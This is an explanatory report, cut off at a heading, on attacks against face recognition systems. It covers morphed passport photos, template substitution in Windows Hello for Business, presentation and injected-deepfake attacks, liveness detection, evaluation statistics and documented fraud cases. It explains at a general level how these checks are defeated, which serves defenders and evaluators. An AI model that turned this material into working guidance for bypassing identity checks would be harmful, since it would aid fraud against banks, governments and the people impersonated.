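Morphing also produces a reference that matches more than one person, but does so by blending their photographs. Suppose a man wanted by the police looks a little like a friend with a clean record. They blend their faces into one picture, and the friend applies for a passport with it. The passport is genuine, and both men can use it. Ngan and Grother (2025) explain in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* that a border guard will notice the resemblance to either man, and a face recognition system will compute a high enough score to let either through.

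Here is an example with invented numbers. Let the two men's templates be a = (0.8, 0.6, 0) and b = (0, 0.6, 0.8). Their similarity is 0.36, so with a threshold of 0.7, neither could use the other's passport. The midpoint of the two templates is (0.4, 0.6, 0.4), or about m = (0.49, 0.73, 0.49) after scaling to length one. Its similarity to each of them is

⟨a, m⟩ = ⟨b, m⟩ ≈ 0.82,

so the system accepts both.

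In general, if two templates have similarity c, the scaled midpoint has similarity √((1 + c)/2) to each. This is about 0.71 even for c = 0, far above the thresholds of real systems. A morph therefore doesn't have to land exactly on the midpoint. (Blending two pictures does not average their templates exactly, because the model isn't linear.)

A threshold above 0.71 would in theory reject at least one of two people whose templates are at right angles. But passports stay valid for years, and a genuine holder's score drops as they age, so a border gate can't be that strict.

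If applicants can supply their own photographs, an attacker can submit a morph without hijacking the system. Ngan and Grother worry about this case. Wu and colleagues argue that morphs pose a limited threat to physical face logins, because an attacker would have to hijack the system to insert the picture.

NIST's *FATE MORPH*, last updated in January 2026, measures how readily recognition algorithms accept morphs. It reports the share of morphs that match *both* contributors at an FMR of 1 in 10,000. NIST plots this share against the error rate on ordinary photographs, because an algorithm could reject every morph by rejecting everyone. Developers can also submit algorithms designed to resist morphs.

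The same programme tests two kinds of software for detecting morphs. Single-image detectors look for traces of blending in the suspicious photograph, such as odd skin texture or irregularities around the iris. Ngan and Grother report that these detectors work well on morphs from a program they were trained on, but often very poorly on morphs from an unfamiliar one. Differential detectors compare the suspicious photograph with a trusted one, such as a live picture taken at the border, so a passport office that has only the submitted photograph can't use them. They are more consistent across morphing methods because they usually rely on differences in identity instead of traces left by a particular program.

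False alarms limit both kinds of detector. NIST compares detectors at a setting where they wrongly flag 0.3% of genuine photographs. At that rate, an office that receives 10,000 applications a day would have to investigate about 30 innocent people daily. Nobody knows what share of applications contain morphs, but if it were one in 10,000, even a detector that missed none would raise about 30 false alarms for each morph it caught.

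At an automatic border gate, a false alarm delays a traveller. Ngan and Grother suggest that an operator could compensate by making the face comparison slightly less strict, which would also let through more impostors who don't use a morph. The gate could skip the morph check for passports from countries that take the photographs themselves.

It is better to keep morphs off passports in the first place. Ngan and Grother recommend taking the photograph in person with a trained attendant, or having a certified photographer send it directly to the passport office. An unattended photo booth can also work if nobody can tamper with its pictures and it can detect a morph held up on a tablet. When someone renews a passport, the office can compare the new photograph with their earlier ones. A morph would usually still match, but with an unusually low score.

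### Replacing the stored template

An attacker who can write to the database doesn't need a blended face. She can replace the user's template with her own, which links the user's name to her face. Even a perfect matcher and a perfect liveness check would then accept her, because she is a live person whose face matches the stored template.

In 2025, Tillmann Osswald and Baptiste David of the German security company ERNW demonstrated this against Windows Hello for Business, which lets employees log in to company computers and networks with their face. They described the research, which was part of a project funded by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, in Insinuator's *Windows Hello for Business* (2025). TechSpot reports that at the Black Hat security conference, one of them enrolled his face on a separate computer, and they transferred his template to the target machine.

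The attack required local administrator rights on that machine, which already give control of the computer. A fake login can add access to the company's other systems, because Windows Hello for Business also unlocks a cryptographic key that identifies the user to them. The attacker could therefore gain the network access of another person enrolled on the same laptop, such as a senior administrator.

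Windows had encrypted the template database, but a local administrator could decrypt it. To prevent substitution, a system has to keep the templates and the keys that protect them where even an administrator can't change them, and check that each template still belongs to the user who enrolled it. Microsoft offers Enhanced Sign-in Security to address this, but Petri's *Critical Vulnerability in Windows Hello for Business Could Allow Unauthorized Device Access* notes that not all devices support it.

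## What if the face or the video is fake?

An attacker who can't change the model or the enrolled reference can still show the login system a picture of the user, Alice. If it is a good likeness, the model correctly reports a match, and the system wrongly treats the match as proof that she is in front of the camera.

A face recognition algorithm should reject a photograph of Alice as good as those in NIST's tests about as rarely as it rejects Alice herself. For the best algorithms, that is less than 0.2% of the time, even at an FMR of one in a million. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because it would lock out Alice about as often as it stopped her photograph. The login needs other evidence that a live person is present and that the picture came from the camera.

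### In front of the camera or behind it

In a presentation attack, the attacker holds a printed photo or a tablet up to a working camera, or wears a mask, and the camera accurately records the fake.

An injection attack replaces the camera's data. CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), a technical specification from the European standards organisation, defines it as swapping the captured sample for another before the system extracts features, which in a face login means before the model computes the template. Chris Allgrove of Ingenium Biometrics Laboratory says this can happen in the camera feed, in the app or device, or in the connection between the app and the remote service. Biometric Update's *FIDO testing experts address deepfake threat and biometrics certification changes* (2026) reports that he also said vendors disagree about which parts of this path they are responsible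 for.

The system accepts a face when ⟨f(a(c)), y⟩ ≥ t, where c is the camera's picture. In a presentation attack, the attacker shows the camera a fake face, so c is a genuine recording of that fake. An attacker who uses an injection attack instead replaces the camera's picture with another one.

| | Presentation attack | Injection attack |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the pipeline | Before the camera | Between the camera and the model |
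| Typical content | Print, screen or mask | Photograph or video file, live face swap |
| Main defence | Liveness detection | Checks on the device and the source of the data |
| Test document | ISO/IEC 30107-3 | CEN/TS 18099 |

An attacker can play a deepfake on a tablet in front of the camera or feed it into the data stream, so deepfakes aren't a third route. The tablet adds glare and a visible edge, which an injected video doesn't have. *Virtual camera detection* (Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues, 2025) describes attackers who inject prepared videos and others who swap the user's face onto their own during the login. A live swap is more dangerous because the attacker can respond to instructions.

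### How liveness detection works

A passive liveness check analyses the pictures already taken for the login, while an active one requires the user to do something, such as blink or turn their head. Some checks need only an ordinary camera, and others use extra sensors or lights.

Many passive checks examine texture. A printer builds colours from dots, and a screen has a pixel grid that can interfere with the camera's own grid and produce wavy bands. Developers train a network on pictures of live faces and fakes to recognise these traces, but it can also learn less reliable clues. When Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023) zoomed in on prints and tablets until the edges and the attacker's hands were out of view, error rates rose for every algorithm in NIST's evaluation of liveness software, *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*.

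A face recognition system can detect flat fakes, such as printed photos, by checking depth. A time-of-flight sensor measures how long light takes to return from each part of the face. An ordinary camera can estimate depth from movement, because the nose shifts more than the ears when a real head turns, but not when someone tilts a printed photo. A mask has roughly the right depth, so a depth check alone may not catch it.

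Blinking and lip movements rule out a still photograph but not a video. To help detect both videos and masks, the login can flash colours from the phone's screen or shine near-infrared light, then check whether the face reflects them as skin would. Liveness checks may also look for signs of blood flow, as Biometric Update's *Injection attack detection critical to digital security yet often misunderstood* mentions.

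A random challenge stops a recording because the attacker can't know in advance which challenge will appear. Stephanie Schuckers of the University of North Carolina at Charlotte described a check that shows shapes on the phone's screen in random order and looks for their reflections in the user's eyes. If the check shows five shapes, each chosen from four, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible sequences, so a prepared video would match about 0.1% of the time. An attacker using a live face swap doesn't have to guess the sequence, but the software has to generate the right reflection as each shape appears.

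All these checks show only that a live person is present. A stranger wearing adversarial glasses or standing in projected light is also live, so a check may pass them unless the disguise itself looks suspicious.

### Checking where the picture came from

An injected video can be a real recording of Alice, blinking in good light, so it may contain no trace of paper, silicone or editing. Injection detection therefore tries to verify that the data came from a trusted camera on a trusted device.

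ISO/IEC's *Ballot text for NP 25456* (2024), a proposal for an international standard on injection attacks, separates defences against the injection method from defences against the injected content. Defences against the method can include detecting software that imitates a camera and securing the channel that carries the data. Random challenges and searches for editing traces deal with the content.

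A device could sign each picture with a secret key stored in protected hardware, and the server could reject any picture without a valid signature. An attacker could still hold a tablet showing a fake face up to the camera, so the login would also need liveness detection.

Ali Haider, who works for an identity verification company, points out in *Your liveness check passed. Was there ever a camera?* that a web page can usually check less about a device than an app can. Kurmankhojayev's team tested what a web page can find out without analysing the picture. Their page instructed each camera to change its resolution and frame rate, and measured how it responded. A physical camera usually needs time to adjust its hardware, while software that imitates one often responds faster or reports a change it hasn't made.

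They trained and tested their models on 30,000 genuine sessions and 2,812 attacks. The check rejected 14.6% of genuine sessions when set to miss 10% of attacks, 68.3% when set to miss 1%, and 91.7% when set to miss 0.1%.

Even the most lenient of these settings would turn away one genuine user in seven, although Kurmankhojayev and colleagues describe the false alarm rate as low. Their advice to use the check at a lenient setting, as one layer among several, is more convincing. They also report that a larger dataset gave noticeably better results. The method covers only software that poses as a camera, so it would miss data that an attacker replaced later in the process.

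### Two error rates, and the one that matters most

A liveness check gives each attempt a score L and accepts it as live if L is at least some threshold u. As in face matching, two error rates describe the result:

APCER(u) = P(L ≥ u | fake)

BPCER(u) = P(L < u | live person).

The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of fakes that the check classifies as live. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of honest attempts that it classifies as attacks. Raising u lowers APCER and raises BPCER.

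Neither rate is the attacker's chance of getting in, because a fake also has to match the user. With S as the similarity score and t as its threshold, that chance is

P(L ≥ u and S ≥ t | fake) = P(L ≥ u | fake) × P(S ≥ t | fake that passed liveness).

Multiplying the APCER by the share of all fakes that match is correct only if a fake's success on one check is unrelated to its success on the other. Suppose a laboratory tries 100 masks, ten of which are very well made.

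| Masks | Number | Pass liveness | Match the user | Pass both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well made | 10 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| Poorly made | 90 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| All | 100 | 10 | 20 | 8 |

Eight percent of the masks pass both checks, four times the 2% you would get by multiplying the APCER (10%) by the match rate (20%). The rate is higher because the masks that look most alive also look most like the user. An attacker who makes only good masks would succeed 80% of the time.

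Schuckers found that in most of the benchmark datasets for training deepfake detectors, the fakes did not match the person they imitated. A liveness check might miss many of these without letting anyone into an account, because the fakes would fail the face match. Her laboratory also compared face-swapping apps and found that one app's output matched the target in every frame, while another's never did.

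A laboratory can avoid the problem by sending every fake through the whole login and counting how many get in, which CEN calls a full system evaluation. If only the separate rates are available, and both were measured on the same set of fakes, the smaller rate, here 10%, is a safe upper limit on the share that would get in. The product of the two rates could be too low.

### Tests by the Department of Homeland Security

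The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs the most informative public tests of remote identity checks, in which a person proves who they are with a selfie and an identity document. In 2024 it recruited about 660 volunteers and carried out more than 1,200 presentation attacks, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*. It ran another round in 2025. The table combines results from Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation* and *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*.

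| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Active systems tested | 6 | 6 |
| Active systems that let no attack through | 2 | 1 |
| Active systems within the limit for rejecting real users | 0 | 2 |
| Passive systems tested | 15 | 12 |
| Passive systems that let no attack through | 2 | 0 |
| Passive systems within the limit for rejecting real users | 9 | 8 |

The limit for rejecting real users was 3% in 2024 and 5% for active systems in 2025. The attacks may have changed too, so the table doesn't show that the technology got worse.

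Products differ widely. In 2024 the median system missed 2% of attacks with screens and printouts, but one system missed 88%. Ten of twelve active combinations of system and phone stayed within the DHS limit on the simplest class of attacks, and half did on more sophisticated ones. In 2025 the best passive system missed 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of real users. The active system that missed no attacks rejected about 6% of real users.

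An average over all attacks can hide a serious weakness, because an attacker can choose the kind of fake that works best. DHS later reported that the median system in the 2025 round caught only 53% of presentations with the most successful type of fake, according to Biometric Update's *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing*. In the same programme, face matching rejected 99.99% of impostors in more than 7.8 million attempts.

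An impostor who showed his own face had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching, while someone with the best kind of fake had about a 47% chance of passing the median liveness check. The fake would also have to match the victim's face, but if it was a good likeness, the matching step would add little protection.

Detection systems can also reject real users, especially in poor light. In *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) tested nine commercial passive systems for DHS on selfies from 634 volunteers. They used three phone models and judged each system by the phone on which it performed worst. In office light with staff to help, seven systems rejected fewer than 3% of real users. Four stayed below 3% when people took selfies without help, and only one did in near darkness. One system that rejected nobody in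 office light rejected 66% of people in low light on one of the phones.

A statistical model of all nine systems gives a typical rejection rate of 1.4% in office light, 2.8% for selfies without help and 5.4% in low light. The study included no attacks, but Howard and colleagues warn that a company that receives complaints from real users may loosen the liveness threshold. The system would then miss more attacks in good light as well.

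The DHS results so far concern fakes in front of a camera. In September 2026 the department announced that it would also test deepfake detection (Kimery, 2026, *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*). It plans to ask each company that enters a detector to contribute 1,000 deepfake images that its own product catches but others may not. This should show how well detectors handle unfamiliar deepfakes. But a test on images alone would not measure whether a login system can detect a false camera.

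### NIST's test of passive software

In NIST's larger but narrower evaluation, Ngan and colleagues tested 82 algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 images and videos of presentation attacks and 21,000 of honest attempts. They tested only passive software, which uses no special sensors or random challenges, and did not test injection attacks. NIST did not disclose some types of fake, mostly those that few developers could detect reliably.

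The table shows the best result for each type of impersonation attack, using still pictures. The best algorithm often differs from one row to the next.

| Type of fake | Pictures of fakes | Fakes missed when 1% of real users are rejected | Real users rejected when 1% of fakes are missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print or screen | 1,417 | 0% | 0.01% |
| Print or screen, zoomed in | 1,417 | 0.5% | 0.6% |
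| Flexible silicone mask | 207 | 0% | 0.03% |
| Secret type 7 | 4,573 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Secret type 1 | 1,119 | 7% | 6.9% |
| Secret type 4 | 619 | 13% | 20% |

The best software caught every silicone mask, though a mask might seem harder to detect than a photograph. But even the best algorithm for type 4 would have to reject one real user in five to catch 99% of those fakes. No algorithm was best at everything, so the researchers added up the scores of four good ones. The combination beat the best single algorithm on every type of impersonation attack. This helps because, as *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems* (2026) notes, a defender may not know in advance which attack to expect.

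### What a clean laboratory pass proves

ISO/IEC 30107-3 is the international standard for testing liveness detection against presentation attacks and reporting the results. It defines the two error rates above. CEN/TS 18099 is a similar specification for injection attacks and leaves presentation attacks to the ISO/IEC standard. CEN approved it provisionally in 2024, initially for three years. Passing one test doesn't establish protection against the other kind of attack, as Haider stresses.

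CEN treats each combination of an injection method and a type of content as a separate attack type. A login might block a face swap from a false camera but accept the same one when an attacker inserts it inside the app. Its specification also rates how much time, expertise, equipment and product knowledge an attack requires. It covers the rejection of honest users but not the security of cryptographic hardware.

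Companies like to announce that a laboratory made no successful attacks. How much this proves depends on the number of attempts. If an attack really succeeds with probability p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works well once n is more than about 30.

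| Attempts, all unsuccessful | Success rate that remains plausible |
|---|---|
| 5 | Up to 45% |
| 16 | Up to 17% |
| 48 | Up to 6% |
| 150 | Up to 2% |
| 300 | Up to 1% |
| 30,000 | Up to 0.01% |

FaceTec, a liveness-detection company, announced that none of 48 injection attacks succeeded in a test by the laboratory BixeLab, according to Biometric Update's *FaceTec reveals success in advanced biometric PAD, IAD tests by BixeLab, Ingenium*. If each attack was a single independent attempt, the true success rate of such attacks could still be as high as 6%. The test covered three platforms (Android, iOS and the web) and three broad methods of attack. If the laboratory divided the attempts evenly, each platform had 16, and the true rate on any one platform could be as high as 17%. Each combination of platform and method had only about five attempts, so the rate for any one combination could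 be as high as 45%.

The same limit applies to NIST's silicone masks. With no misses in 207 pictures, a miss rate of up to 1.4% remains plausible, and that limit could be higher because several pictures may show the same mask. To support the claim that mask attacks succeed as rarely as false matches at an FMR of 1 in 10,000, a laboratory would need about 30,000 independent attempts that all fail, which is hardly practical with handmade masks.

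Independent attempts are also hard to obtain. *A Novel Active Solution for Two-Dimensional Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2022) describes a test to ISO/IEC 30107-3 with 150 fake and 50 genuine samples from six people. If no fake succeeded and all 150 attempts were independent, the highest plausible success rate would be 2%. But if all the fakes of one person tend to succeed or fail together, the test is closer to six attempts than to 150, and a success rate of up to 39% remains plausible. The 50 genuine samples are also too few to show that the system rarely rejects real users, because a rejection rate of up to 6% would be plausible even if it accepted all of them.

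The calculation covers only the attacks the laboratory tried, so it gives no limit for a better mask or a face-swapping program that appears the following month. *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation* (Burt, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Idemia Public Security's injection detection also blocked every attack in a BixeLab evaluation. To judge such a result, a buyer needs to know how many attempts there were, which methods and platforms they covered, how many real users the system rejected at the same setting, and whether the vendor has changed the product since.

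## Which of these attacks happen in practice?

Criminals get past face checks for money, but mostly with simpler methods than those researchers publish. The documented cases involve forged identity cards, blended or animated photographs, live face swaps, and real people who knowingly or unknowingly lend their faces. Police and prosecutors have not reported that anyone in the cases below calculated a pattern to fool a recognition model.

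A conviction is the best evidence, and an official alert based on banks' reports is also hard to dismiss, even if some of those reports are only suspicions. Police accounts of arrests are more detailed, but they remain allegations until a trial. A researcher's demonstration proves that an attack can work, but not how often criminals use it. Vendors' counts are the weakest evidence, because vendors sell the defence and seldom publish how many checks their figures come from.

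### Court cases and official alerts

Eric Jaklitsch of New Jersey used stolen names, birth dates and Social Security numbers to claim unemployment benefits in California, where ID.me checked claimants' identities for the state. He filed at least 180 false claims between October 2020 and December 2021, according to *New Jersey Man Sentenced to 6.75 Years in Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of California. He sought more than $7.5 million, and the state and federal governments lost at least $3.4 million. An internal investigation at ID.me identified him, and in 2023 a court sentenced him to six years and nine months in prison for this and a second fraud.

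Prosecutors said he wore a large, curly orange wig to verify fake driver's licences from several states, The Daily Beast reported. When he was charged, investigators believed he had filed at least 78 claims, of which the state had granted about 68, according to FindBiometrics' *California Identity System Failed to Recognize Fraudster in a Wig*.

The licences probably carried his own picture. If so, the face comparison correctly matched his selfie to the licence, and the fault lay in using a forged licence as the reference. A more accurate model wouldn't have helped. Comparing each new selfie with those of earlier claimants might have helped, because the same face would have appeared under many names, though searching that many faces also produces chance matches.

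The US Treasury's financial crimes bureau, FinCEN, issued an alert about such frauds in November 2024. FinCEN (2024) reports that banks have filed more reports of suspected deepfakes since 2023, often involving forged identity documents. Criminals opened accounts with identities they were suspected of making with generative AI, and used the accounts to launder money from other frauds.

The alert doesn't give the number of accounts or the amount of money involved. According to the alert, banks often find these forgeries when they review a customer's documents again after the account is open. In those cases the first check had failed, and the bank found out only because something prompted a second review.

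### Blended faces on lost identity cards

In April 2025 Hong Kong police arrested eight people accused of opening bank accounts with altered identity cards, according to the South China Morning Post's *8 arrested over running Hong Kong scam ring* (2025). They allegedly used at least 21 cards that the owners had reported lost, and made 44 applications. According to a copy of the news report in the AI Incident Database, the group merged a scammer's features with the cardholder's photograph and uploaded the scammer's own selfie.

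This is an online version of the passport morph. Unlike in the passport attack, the blended photograph has to match only the scammer, but it must still look enough like the cardholder to seem genuine. The scammer can submit a real selfie, so a liveness check may not help.

A larger case followed in October, when police announced 22 arrests. The South China Morning Post (2025) reported that this group had used the same method between September 2024 and April 2025 to open accounts and apply for loans and credit cards. The group sent the proceeds to 18 accounts held by accomplices. The case involved more than HK$190 million (about US$24 million). The group's activity ended in the month of the earlier arrests, so the two cases may be connected, and adding them up might count some frauds twice.

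Experts blamed the banks' reliance on photographs and their inability to verify applicants' data. Ma reports in *Hong Kong banks urged to use government platform to combat deepfake applications* that the experts urged banks to check new customers through a government platform. This seems a better remedy than a stricter threshold, because the problem is again a forged reference.

In an older Hong Kong case, the count of attacks depends heavily on which loan applications are included. The Standard's *Six arrested for defrauding HK200000 using deepfake face swap program* reported in 2023 that a gang had opened 54 bank accounts and made up to 90 loan applications, four of which succeeded. Fox News reported that at least 20 of the applications used AI and that one of those led to a loan of about $8,937. The other 70 used stolen identity cards. On these figures, about 5% of the AI applications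 succeeded. Few other cases have figures for both attempts and successes.

### Animated photographs and live face swaps

Police in Ahmedabad arrested four people in April 2026 and three more in May over a fraud involving Aadhaar, India's national identity system. According to NDTV's *Gemini To Meta*, the gang turned victims' photographs into short videos with blinking eyes and showed them on a screen to the official equipment. The gang could then replace the phone number linked to a victim's identity record with its own.

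The gang then received the victim's one-time codes, opened bank accounts and applied for loans, according to NDTV's *Interstate Gang Used Deepfakes To Commit Aadhaar Loan Fraud, Busted*. The reports name several banks and lenders but don't give the total number of victims or amount of money. The arrests stopped the gang, and the police advised people to lock their biometric data in the official app so that nobody can use it to authenticate.

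In August 2026, Spanish police arrested a man in Murcia who had allegedly made 38 attempts to impersonate more than 30 real people. His target was a company that issues digital signature certificates after a video call. Europa Press' *Detenido al fallar la máscara facial de IA* reports that he held up forged identity cards while software replaced his face with the one on the card. The company had already noticed suspicious requests. Then the software lagged during a call, and the staff could see his real face for about a second.

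Police haven't said how many of the 38 attempts succeeded, according to Help Net Security's *Split-second deepfake glitch blows digital certificate fraudster’s cover* (2026). The glitch was also luck that a company can't plan for, and faster software will make such glitches rarer.

The case involving the most accounts is from Brazil, where the federal police acted in 2025 against a gang that had got into about 3,000 accounts on Gov.br, the government's login for public services. The gang used deepfakes, simulated videos and highly realistic masks, according to Souza Júnior (2025), in *O novo estágio da criminalidade cibernética no Brasil*. That is a newspaper opinion piece, which is weaker evidence than a court record, and its figure covers all three methods together.

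### Frauds with real faces

Some gangs use real people instead of fake faces. In January 2026, police in Brazil's Federal District raided a group that recruited vulnerable people, whom it called "actors", to pass the facial checks for new bank accounts, while other members forged the identity papers. Correio Braziliense's *Grupo montava 'escritórios do crime' para fraudar servidores públicos do DF* (2026) reports two confirmed cases, with losses of R$244,131.79 at one bank and R$120,000 at another.

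In Hong Kong, a gang ran a health supplement shop and tricked at least 41 people, mostly elderly, into having their faces scanned. The gang was opening bank accounts in the victims' names, while the victims thought they were activating a shop membership. It laundered nearly HK$10 million through the accounts, according to The Standard's *Supplement store used as front to lure elderly into dummy account scam*. When banks began to ask for fresh face scans before large transfers, the gang invited the victims back.

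The fraud came to light in April 2026 because one victim mentioned the discounts to relatives, who became suspicious. Every technical check could have worked correctly, since the right person was alive and in front of a real camera but did not know what the scan was for.

### Demonstrations and tools for sale

Jake Moore, an adviser at the security company ESET, described two tests of working systems at the RSAC 2026 security conference in San Francisco. In the first, he opened a bank account with a doctored identity document and an injected video, according to Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity pro demonstrates IAD importance for facial recognition at RSAC 2026*. ESET's own site, WeLiveSecurity, reports that he closed the account and told the bank, which has since blocked that method. The test shows that the attack was possible at that bank, but not how often it would succeed.

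For the second test, Moore put himself on a watchlist at a London railway station and walked through the monitored area. Face-swapping software replaced his face with Tom Cruise's in the camera feed, and the system never flagged him. This dodging attack required access to the video between the camera and the recognition software, which a wanted person wouldn't normally have.

*Biometric authentication and how to bypass it* (Laskov, 2026) describes a broader test that came out in November 2026. Dan Borgogno and Javier Bernardo spent eight months testing eight banking and finance apps and five biometric software kits for Android, and found each vulnerable to at least one of their techniques. This suggests that such weaknesses aren't confined to a few careless companies. Still, a criminal may not have eight months, and a weakness in an app doesn't mean anybody has stolen money through it.

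Such tools are also sold. *MIT Technology Review* examined 22 public Telegram channels and groups that offered stolen biometric data and software for bypassing banks' identity checks, according to Biometric Update's *KYC bypass tools sold on Telegram to defeat biometric checks*. *Researchers uncover Android toolkit built to fool live identity checks* (Okunytė, August 2026) reports on a toolkit that makes fake photos and videos appear to come from a live camera.

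Sellers have a reason to exaggerate how well their products work, and some may be cheating their customers. These finds are good evidence that someone supplies the tools and expects buyers, but they don't show how many people use the tools or how often a bank accepts the result.

### Why growth percentages say little

iProov, a company that sells face verification, reported a 1,151% increase in injection attacks over a year, according to Biometric Update's *AI deepfakes push biometric industry toward measurable assurance*. The number of attacks would have risen by about that much if it went from 2 to 25, or from 20,000 to 250,000. Even the two totals would not be enough, because a company records more attacks if it gains customers or improves its detector. The figures below are invented.

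| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | 1,000,000 | 2,500,000 |
| Share that are injection attacks | 0.01% | 0.025% |
| Attacks | 100 | 625 |
| Share of attacks detected | 40% | 80% |
| Attacks recorded | 40 | 500 |

The recorded attacks rise by 1,150%, but an individual check is only 2.5 times as likely to be an attack as before, and 3,999 out of 4,000 checks are still honest. The table also leaves out false alarms. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of honest checks, it would add about 2,500 false alarms to the second year's count, five times the number of real attacks it caught.

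Absolute counts are more useful, but they also need a denominator. The security company Group-IB recorded 8,065 attempts to get past one financial institution's liveness checks with injected deepfakes between January and August 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Deepfake-as-a-Service revolutionizing biometrics spoofing and identity fraud*. That is about 33 a day, which would be about one in 12 applications if the institution handled 100,000 in that time, but fewer than one in 1,000 if it handled ten million. The count also doesn't measure how many attempts succeeded.

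Group-IB's *Deepfake Fraud* (2024) extrapolated from an earlier case. The company found more than 1,100 deepfake fraud attempts at one client, an Indonesian lender, and from that investigation estimated potential losses of $138.5 million for the whole country. The attempts are evidence of an attack on that lender, but the national estimate depends on assumptions about all the others.

Cases counted in totals for "deepfake fraud" may not involve face recognition. In November 2026 a US court unsealed an indictment over thefts of about $129 million, in which the accused allegedly used AI to imitate chief executives on calls and persuade employees to transfer money. Biometric Update's *Deepfake CEOs, stolen lawyer identities fuel alleged $129M fraud* notes that they did not have to get past any biometric system. In a survey cited by Biometric Update's *AI fraud pushes identity defenses toward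 IAD and continuous verification* (2026), 12% of US fraud victims noticed a deepfake or other AI in 2025, but this could have been in a phone call.

Reassuring figures can be based on just as little evidence. HSBC reported that none of about 20 deepfake attempts got past its controls in a test, according to Biometric Update's *Hong Kong banks test AI deepfake detection in HKMA sandbox*. Even if the attempts were independent, an attack success rate of up to 14% would still be plausible.

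### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Several years before most of these cases, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argued that people who attack machine learning systems in practice use simple tactics. Researchers had concentrated on sophisticated algorithms, and companies had largely ignored their work because the companies saw other threats every day.

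Apruzzese and colleagues looked for exceptions and, in slides for a 2023 conference, reported finding no incident in the AI Incident Database that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They then obtained data from a security company whose software detects phishing websites. In July 2022 the software could not confidently classify some 9,000 phishing pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data, and in a small subset of the rest the researchers found tricks that phishers had known for decades.

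Their explanation is that attackers choose whichever working method takes the least money and effort. Researchers usually measure effort by the number of queries, which leaves out people's time. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. A fraudster who can pay an "actor" to sit in front of the camera has even less reason to use a mathematical attack.

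One reply is that sophisticated attacks have become easier to carry out. In 2026 Kim and colleagues needed only 100 similarity scores per victim to make faces that a commercial service usually accepted. Somebody could package such a method as software for buyers who don't understand it. Criminals already buy ready-made tools, as the Telegram channels show.

However, *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* warns that published success rates can be misleading. Papers had reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but such attacks worked less well against real cloud services because the papers made several common mistakes. This criticism applies less to Kim's group, which attacked Amazon's service directly. But a login seldom shows its scores, and Kim's group didn't have to get past a liveness check.

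The absence of gradients may also matter less than it seems. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker could try random changes and keep the best, instead of calculating which changes help. This cruder search would exploit the same weakness in the model. The paper assumed this about attackers rather than observing it. Trial-and-error attacks on face recognition do exist, but they usually need far more queries than attacks that use gradients.

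Successful attacks may also go unrecorded. Companies may not notice that somebody has got past an identity check, or may report it only much later, as Biometric Update observes about the tools on Telegram. The AI Incident Database can't fill this gap when its entry is a copy of a news story, since reporters rarely learn how an attacker made a picture. The most successful attacks would also be missing from the phishing data, because Apruzzese's group studied pages that made the detector uncertain, and an attack that worked really well would have made it confidently wrong.

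More recent papers don't add much independent evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which is about software that detects network intrusions, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such software. But it cites Apruzzese for this claim, so the two papers shouldn't count as separate evidence.

For face checks, Apruzzese's side has the better case at present. The known frauds all used simpler methods, and those methods still work. Some successful attacks surely go unrecorded, but nothing suggests that these use gradients more often than good face swaps or forged cards. Still, Apruzzese and colleagues end their slides by asking again whether real attackers compute gradients, and they answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

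### What data would settle it?

Investigators would need a sample of successful attacks, chosen without regard to method. They could start with accounts that were exposed as fraudulent when money disappeared or the real person complained. This would avoid the bias of studying only attacks that a detector flagged, though it would still miss frauds that nobody discovered.

For each account, the company would need to have kept the captured images, the similarity and liveness scores, device information and a record of earlier attempts. Investigators could then test the images on unrelated recognition models. A good face swap of Alice should match her on nearly all of them and also look like her to a person. A picture fitted to one model may score highly on that model and poorly on others. Dozens of different faces submitted against one reference would be another sign of an attack on the recognition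 model. Keeping these records creates a security risk, because the face images are worth stealing.

The sample wouldn't have to be huge. If investigators found no calculated picture in 300 independent frauds, such pictures would plausibly account for at most 1% of discovered frauds, provided the tests could reliably recognise them. Companies would also have to publish the total number of checks and sort their confirmed frauds by route before anyone could estimate how common each attack is.

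They would also need to use the same categories. *Beyond 'deepfake'* (Singal, 2026) reports that the identity company Persona and researchers at the University at Buffalo published a taxonomy in September 2026, meant to give the industry a common language for selfie fraud. The US Treasury's reporting system is much coarser, because FinCEN asks banks to mark their reports with a single key term that covers both a forged passport photograph and a faked call from a boss.

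## What does a false acceptance give the attacker?

The attacker wants a false match for what the system does afterwards, such as opening a door or paying out money. Security engineers distinguish three steps. In identification, a person claims to be a particular user, for example by typing Alice's user name. Authentication checks that claim, for example by comparing faces. Authorisation determines what the user may do, such as read a document or approve a payment.

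A false match is an error in authentication. Even if the authorisation step then works correctly, it gives the attacker all of Alice's permissions, so the error does far more harm if she is a system administrator than if she can only book meeting rooms.

### From a match to a session

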